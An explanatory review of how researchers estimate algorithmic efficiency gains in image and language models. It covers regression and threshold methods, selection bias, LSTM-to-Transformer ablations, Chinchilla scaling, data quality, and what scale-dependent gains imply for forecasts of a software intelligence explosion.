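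Residual connections, which ResNet introduced to image recognition in 2015, add a layer's input to its output. The layer then has to learn only a correction, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them. The Transformer, which Google researchers published for translating text in 2017, less than two years after ResNet, uses them too. The Transformer also normalizes its internal values, but with layer normalization, which works on one example at a time instead of a batch.

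### Use of the estimates since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate for image recognition, although Ho and colleagues applied a similar model to text in 2024. OpenAI planned to keep a public list of efficiency records and invited researchers to submit theirs. The list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), went online in April 2020. According to an index of software projects, as of January 2025 it had not changed since 1 June 2020.

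Forecasters still use the old figures. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) quotes the 16-month halving time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines the nine-month figure with three other estimates to study whether AI systems doing AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in its result, more than all the other inputs together.

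## Language models: estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by retraining small networks. Retraining a decade of large language models would cost far too much, so researchers mostly work from records of existing models. For each model, they need the release date, the training compute, and some measure of capability. The resulting estimates of compute-equivalent gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold per year.

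### Two ways to use the records

The threshold method follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of capability:

1. Choose a performance threshold, such as a score of 40 on some test.
2. Find the first model that reached it and note its training compute.
3. Pick out each later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
4. Plot the compute of these models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly gain.
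5. Repeat for other thresholds and average the slopes.

Step 3 often leaves only a handful of models, sometimes released close together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year. If the models had come out six months apart, the same saving would have given a rate of 25-fold a year. Presumably neither company's methods improved fivefold in that month, and the two companies' methods had already differed before it.

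Erdil and Besiroglu used the regression method for image recognition. In this method, researchers fit an equation for capability to all the models at once, then calculate how much extra compute would have the same effect as a year of better methods. A single pair of models can't distort the result as badly, but the result depends on having the right equation.

### Fitting a scaling law to old and new models

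In 2024 Ho and colleagues applied the regression method to language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring capability by how well each model predicted text. They took the scaling law from the first section and let better methods shrink both error terms every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}} t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. They dropped the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it well from their data.

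In this equation, better methods act like extra parameters and extra text. Effective parameters grow by a factor of e^(α_year/α) each year, and effective text by e^(β_year/β). Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. If effective parameters grew 1.5-fold a year and effective text 2-fold, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year.

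Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models with published results on three standard text datasets, but only 231 had all the data they needed. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the first version of the paper, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The later conference version gives 6.1 months for the preferred equation and 7.5 months across the different equations. Its abstract gives a rounded figure of 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. That is about a 3-fold gain per year, though the interval allows for 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

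Anson Ho of Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, also found a bug in the code, but Ho says it did not change the numbers much.

The estimated rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The records contain no direct example of a saving even half that large, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023. The same regression put the compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer at 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. The data become sparse when split into subsets. When Ho and colleagues left out the Transformers to see how fast other designs had improved, the interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months, which doesn't rule out that methods got worse.

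### One scale for many benchmarks

Predicting text is only an indirect measure of what people want from a model, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

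where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the function from the previous section that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α says how sharply scores rise around that point. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

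The scale works because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model X took only an easy test, Z only a hard one, and Y both. Y's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so X and Z can be compared. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They fixed the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method with different units.

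A single number for overall capability leaves out some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are better at coding and worse at guessing locations from photographs than that number predicts.

To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers related capability to training compute F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the value of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. With k fixed, b was calculated for every model, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. That yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

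The result is very sensitive to k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, with 95% intervals that together run from 1 to 50. The researchers also tried other ways of analysing much the same data:

| Analysis | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6 |
| k from the Llama families, models with the best methods (highest b) | 9 |
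| k from all models, ignoring dates, most capable models | 2.7 |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20 |
| Threshold method, median of ten capability ranges | 10 |

The figure of 2.7 is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting compute without dates attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Fitting compute and dates together doesn't fully solve the problem, because compute grew as methods improved, which makes their effects hard to separate.

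Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon rises as a power γ of effective compute, which gives

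$$g_{\text{methods}} = \frac{g_{\text{horizon}}}{\gamma} - g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each g is a yearly growth rate in logarithms. They estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In round numbers, time horizons have doubled every seven months, or risen 3.3-fold a year, which would take about 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew 4-fold a year, better methods had to supply the other factor of 3.5. Their own estimate from the detailed data is also 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Most of the time horizons behind γ were themselves estimates from benchmark scores, and two families are little to base it on.

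### Following the cheapest models

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argued that the simpler threshold method deserved more trust, partly because it uses more models than the dozen Llamas behind k. Scher measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line for every fifth point on it. Some of the lines were:

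| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median of all the slopes is 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using weights chosen by judgement, and got 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Without the line for a score of 45, the same weights give about 25-fold.

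That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. A critic in the comments argued that the high average came mainly from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

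Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for the following year implied about 13-fold, so Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about what would happen.

### Few models with known compute

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from what is known about a model's size, data or hardware. Errors matter most in the threshold method. Underestimating a model's compute makes the model look unusually efficient and puts it on the line, whereas an overestimate usually leaves it off. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold, largely because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models. Scher corrected those figures, but smaller errors of the same kind probably remain.

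| Study | Models from | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Regression | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Regression | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Regression | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Threshold | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 |

Anson Ho, who worked on two of these studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and guessed that the true rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement, which Ho suggests might vary from day to day. It is meant to include post-training, for which there is little public data.

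Ho is also suspicious of a rate as high as 10-fold a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would mean about a million-fold gain, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho suggests that better training data and a few methods that save more compute at larger scales could explain such a rate. From a simple comparison, Ho calculates a lower rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

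### When developers' methods differ

The equation used by Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed that this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low.

In an invented example, each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score. Lab B uses four times as much compute as lab A. A year later, both labs have doubled their compute and made their methods four times as efficient, so both scores have risen by three points. A researcher who can't see the quality of each lab's methods has to infer the value of compute from the gap between the labs:

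| Lab B's methods, compared with lab A's | Lab B's lead | Points credited to each doubling of compute | Estimated yearly gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as efficient | 4 points | 2 | 1.4 |
| Equally efficient | 2 points | 1 | 4 |
| Half as efficient | 1 point | 0.5 | 32 |

The true gain is 4 in every row. In the first row, the researcher thinks one doubling of compute explains two of the three points. That leaves one point for methods, which is equivalent to half a doubling of compute. The estimate is too low if labs with better methods use more compute, and too high if they use less.

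Either pattern is plausible. A company with excellent engineers may also have the largest datasets, or its better methods may let it release the best product without a huge training run while a rival spends heavily to keep up. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between methods and the amount of training data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

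Whitfill also suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the growth rate about ninefold. They estimate the rate of progress in using data by dividing β_year by β, the exponent for data, so a β that is too low makes the rate too high. Their regression gave a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed gave about 0.37. If the overall growth rate were overstated by the same factor, a 3-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%.

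Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a good reason to doubt it is that leaving out the irreducible loss makes β look smaller even without selection bias. With the constants from the first section, β is 0.28, but 1% more text lowers the total loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens by only about 0.06%, because most of that loss is irreducible. The same omission also shrinks β_year, so the ratio between the two may be roughly right.

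Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of the problem by letting developers differ. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro. Their equation is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

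where y is the score and C is training compute. The period term is the same for all developers, the developer term is the same for all of a developer's models, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing a term by β_c, which they estimated at 0.789, converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period term rose by 0.692 between the first period and the last, which gives a shared gain of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

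The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this comes to roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimates from the earlier regressions. But the term was already 0.702 in the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024. The equation shows no shared progress after that, so a steady yearly rate fits these data poorly.

Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release period. The developer term removes only lasting differences between companies, so Whitfill's bias could still arise if a company gives its biggest budgets to its best or worst recipes.

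### Benchmarks that models were trained towards

Newer models may also look more efficient because their developers trained them for the tests. Scher's index gives considerable weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks that require software tools, and two years earlier few developers were training models for these.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by dividing recent benchmarks according to whether any leading developer had publicly reported results on them. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test is evidence against large distortions but doesn't rule out small ones. At the average value of k, 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of training compute.

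When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5 to 11, and the gap between a developer's most and least efficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the most capable models. A regulator estimating how soon small developers could copy a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate, while someone forecasting what the best models will do next needs the frontier rate.

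The threshold method measures catch-up directly, by comparing the compute first used to reach a score with the smaller amount used to reach it later. Frontier progress is harder to observe, because it requires knowing how much compute old methods would have needed to match today's best models, and nobody uses old methods to train models that capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate this by extrapolating the trend line for a model family, and Whitfill and colleagues do the same with time horizons. The 2024 regression fits one rate to both strong and weak models, so its result applies to the frontier only if better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale, and some do not.

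Developers catching up to an existing model know that its performance is achievable, and they can train on its outputs. Scher counts these advantages because real developers have them. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because they want to know what a developer could do without a stronger model to learn from.

Mertens and colleagues found that the adjusted score rose from 30% to 85% between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their data. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for the whole improvement. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a guess by outsiders, and Mertens and colleagues accept that such figures are very uncertain, but they got similar results when they left them out.

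By contrast, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down and distilled to make Minitron. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Reasoning models also complicate these estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to run. Part of the saving in training is therefore offset by the higher cost of using the model.

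### What the records reveal about how methods spread

Each record lists a date and a developer, so researchers can see when a second or third company reached a given capability and how much compute it used. They usually can't see which methods the company used, or whether it invented them, read about them, or hired someone who knew them.

This makes slow adoption easy to mistake for invention. Suppose one lab invents a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and another tenth of all labs adopt it each year. The geometric mean of the labs' gains then grows by a factor of 10^0.1 a year, or 26%, for ten years. A researcher who assumes that all labs have the same methods would report ten years of steady progress, even though there was only one invention.

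Mertens and colleagues can distinguish between developers, and they conclude from the large differences that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, but the evidence is limited. A company's advantage may come from a secret technique, but it may also come from a published one that others chose not to use, or from training data that suits the test. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, are well known for being trained on synthetic text. To measure how fast methods spread, the researchers would need to track how the gaps between developers change over time, and they had too few models per company to do so.

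Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer started using a method, because the developer may have used it internally for months before the release. A company that distils a rival's model can reproduce some of its abilities without learning how the rival trained it, so capabilities can spread quickly while the methods behind them stay secret.

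## From LSTM to Transformer: experiments on where the gains came from

Records of published models show that language models came to need less compute, but not which changes were responsible. To find out, researchers have to train models with and without each change. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main improvements of 2012 to 2023, hoping to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from records. They attribute most of the gain they could explain to the switch from one kind of network, the LSTM, to another, the Transformer.

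### How the two networks read text

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from the 1990s, was the usual recurrent network for language before 2017. At every token, it updates each number c in its memory:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \times c_{\text{old}} + i \times g$$

Here g is new information from the current token, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1. f sets how much of the old value to keep, and i sets how much of g to add. If the old value is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and g is 1, the new value is 2.3. When f stays close to 1, information can last for many tokens.

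An LSTM has to fit everything it retains about earlier text into a fixed-length list of numbers. A layer with d numbers in its memory has about 8d² parameters, so a hundred times as many parameters provide only ten times as much memory. The network also can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999, which makes it hard to keep a graphics chip's thousands of arithmetic units busy.

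A Transformer keeps separate information about every token. For each one it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each available token j to get a score s, and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It then takes the weighted average of the values. If two tokens score 3 and 1, their weights are 88% and 12%. This operation, called attention, lets the network draw directly on a relevant word hundreds of tokens back. In training, the whole text is already available, so the network can process all its tokens at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

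*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Transformer's advantage at large scale mainly to processing tokens in parallel. This saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't explain a gain measured in FLOP. *GATE* lists the difference between serial and parallel computing among the things that effective compute doesn't capture. The LSTM's limited memory is a more plausible reason for the gain, though Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain without testing its cause.

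### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see what it contributes. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and swapped in one older component at a time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

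| Change from older to newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale values before each layer rather than after it | 1.87 |
| Adjust parameters with AdamW rather than stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Mark the positions of tokens by rotations rather than sine waves | 1.44 |
| Use SwiGLU rather than GeLU as the network's nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| Use a simpler way of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
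| Change how the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such gains multiply, as researchers often assume, and found that the combined gain was smaller than the product. They built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, with all these older components except the optimizer. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7.

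They suggest that a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, replacing one component at a time exaggerates what each contributes. In CPLEX, removing one type of cutting plane at a time had the opposite effect, because the remaining types could partly make up for the missing one.

Sanderson and colleagues did the reverse experiment, adding improvements to an older design. In a model with about 50 million parameters, layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention gave gains of 1.84x, 1.87x and 1.06x when added separately. Adding all three gave 3.48x, close to the 3.65x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. That fits the analogy, because nothing in the older design depended on the new parts.

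The size of the mismatch in the retro Transformer is uncertain. Curves fitted to models of many sizes gave 1.33, but individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the LSTM comparison, individual runs gave 5.9 instead of 7.9, which makes that mismatch larger.

Gundlach and colleagues could not easily test some other changes at this size, so they took estimates from published work. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9, these give about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

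### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, on the same web text. They fitted each network's best results with the formula L = 1.9 + A·C^(−a), where L is the loss, 1.9 is the irreducible loss and C is the training compute:

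| Network | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger exponent a means loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent rose substantially between the LSTM and the first Transformer, and only slightly after that.

A difference in exponents makes the gain depend on scale. Suppose the reducible loss, meaning the part above the irreducible level, is A·C^(−a) for an old method and B·C^(−b) for a new one. If the old method with compute C matches the new method with compute C/f, then

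$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b}$$

and solving for f gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

When a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the gain grows as C^(1/6), so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.2. If C stands for the new method's compute instead, the exponent is b/a − 1, or 0.2, and the same increase multiplies the gain by about 4.

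On that second basis, the fitted curves give the retro Transformer a gain over the LSTM of about 6.5 at 1e15 FLOP and 29 at 1e17. This growth is estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to experimental results, unlike the growth of the savings on Poisson's equation.

Sanderson and colleagues also looked for scale dependence in small GPT-2-style models, but their evidence is weaker. They tested only two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and stopped training long before the models had finished learning. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, went from harmful in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52) to nearly neutral in the larger (0.96). But by their own definition, the gain in the larger model should have been above 1, because the model ended with a lower loss with sparse attention than the baseline did. They classify layer normalization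 and rotary encoding as independent of compute, yet the combined gain of these two and FlashAttention fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

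Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the constants from the first section, the best choice makes N grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. For a budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, the two rules and the loss formula give:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
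|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

The second model could reach a loss of 2.22 with about 3.5e21 FLOP, so correcting the balance gives a gain of 3.7. This gain also depends on scale. The same formulas give a gain of about 1.2 at 1e20 FLOP and 18 at 1e24, if a developer had kept following Kaplan's rule that far.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. After Hoffmann and colleagues published the new rule, other developers could adopt it by changing two numbers. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter in 2020. The largest of Meta's first Llama models, released less than a year after the Chinchilla paper, was trained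 on more than 20.

### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and combined the results:

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
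| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenization and many small innovations, or from errors in the slopes.

The slopes are the weakest part of the argument. The LSTM runs reached only about 1e17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. Raising or lowering the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed to the results at 1e16 FLOP, changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference gave 6,930. Both this reconstruction and the original estimate are so uncertain that their rough agreement is weak confirmation of either.

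The measured slope may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings may exist. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size. They trained the Transformer and the LSTM on passages of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's learning signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time. This limit follows a strong recipe from 2017, but it may handicap larger models.

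The original 2017 Transformer experiments provide a rough check at a larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues compare the Transformer's compute with that of translation systems that had similar or worse scores. The smaller Transformer used 3.3e18 FLOP, against 7.7e19 for an earlier system, a 23-fold gain. The larger one used 2.3e19 FLOP, against 1.2e21, a 52-fold gain, but its rival was an ensemble of several separately trained networks. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a gain of about 90-fold at 3.3e18 FLOP. The comparison isn't exact, since translation is a different task and some of the rival systems were not LSTMs. Still, it suggests that the gain was large but may be smaller than the curves imply.

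Ho and colleagues estimated a single gain of 7.2 for the Transformer, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, across models of very different sizes. If the true gain grows with compute, an equation that allows only one figure will tend to attribute the rest of the gain to the passage of time, as though researchers had kept finding new methods.

### Exponential progress against an LSTM, none against a Transformer

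The fitted exponents imply that a modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM grows with compute as C^0.39. A lab that kept training the same Transformer with four times as much compute each year would therefore see the gain grow by about 71% a year. Gundlach and colleagues do a similar calculation for Transformers with mixture-of-experts, using the historical growth of compute, and get 63% a year, which is more than an 11-fold increase over five years.

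If the reference is an ordinary Transformer instead, the gain stays at a factor of 2 every year, so its growth rate is zero, because they assume that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which that gain also grows with compute, so the true growth rate against an ordinary Transformer was probably above zero.

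The gain from new algorithms also depends on the scale of training. According to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms at 1e16 FLOP may have improved only 20-fold in a decade when Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement. If so, a university group training small models would have gained less from new algorithms than from new chips, while a company with the largest training runs gained a factor of thousands from the same published methods.

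### Data against model design

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han experimented with datasets. They covered the years 2019 to 2025, with model recipes ranging from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and datasets ranging from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its creators trained a classifier to pick out useful text.

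At 1e19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Over six years, these work out to 51% and 24% a year. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted. The sum of a model effect and a data effect accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

The 2019 recipe was already a Transformer, so the figure of 3.7 leaves out the switch from LSTM to Transformer, which dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total. The results are therefore compatible. The Transformer's design seems to have improved slowly after 2019, at least as measured in FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reached a similar view from published studies, guessing that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 came to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year.

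The gain from better data may be smaller for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully selected text because it can't absorb much, whereas a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times, which works less well than using a larger, less filtered dataset. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scales but became harmful at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP in which the best new dataset had a roughly tenfold gain, but most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

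Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which leading developers use heavily. Their experiments also can't show how much data contributed to the skills that models acquire after pretraining.

### Two calculations for one year's progress

Scale dependence matters for predicting whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, often called a software intelligence explosion. In a common model, this happens if efficiency grows faster than research effort, meaning the return to research is above 1. If part of the measured efficiency growth came from training larger models, that part would not continue once compute stopped growing.

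Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an invented example. A company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 3e25 in 2026, and improves its methods in between. It can calculate the gain at either scale:

| Scale of the comparison | Compute with 2026 methods | Compute 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
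| New | 3e25 | 1e26 | 3.3 |
| Old | 1e25 | 2.5e25 | 2.5 |

The second calculation comes closer to a world with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that companies do the first, but thinks the resulting error is small. Last year's methods and this year's both include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. The calculation overstates only the gains from methods added during the year, by the amount due to one year's growth in compute.

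Even an error of this size could matter near the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about 24% smaller than one of 3.3, so an estimated return of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Tadepalli found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations and described efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge". But Davidson's numbers are made up, and the real correction could be much smaller or larger. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

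Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees a bigger problem with existing estimates of the return. They rely on public records covering many years in which training compute grew enormously, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from scaling up a few old ideas. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, because better data or better reinforcement learning tasks might raise capabilities without larger training runs. Ho also thinks efficiency has recently improved faster than the older estimates assumed, which would raise the return.

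Both positions could be right, since they are partly about different figures. Davidson's argument covers a company's yearly comparisons, and Ho's covers public estimates over long periods. Yearly comparisons at a fixed scale would help settle the matter, but few are public. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the records of a contest to train small language models quickly, and estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

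Neither of Davidson's calculations shows what researchers would have discovered with fixed compute. The researchers who developed the 2026 methods could run larger experiments and were choosing methods for larger models. With less compute, they might have missed some of those methods or found others that worked better at the old scale. Forethought argues that the effect could go in either direction, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, but today's much larger computers may let researchers discover many methods that nobody could have tested before.

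### How the Transformer replaced the LSTM

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which kept attention and removed the recurrent part. The smaller of their two main models took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips, so many other groups could afford to check the result. Google released code the same month.

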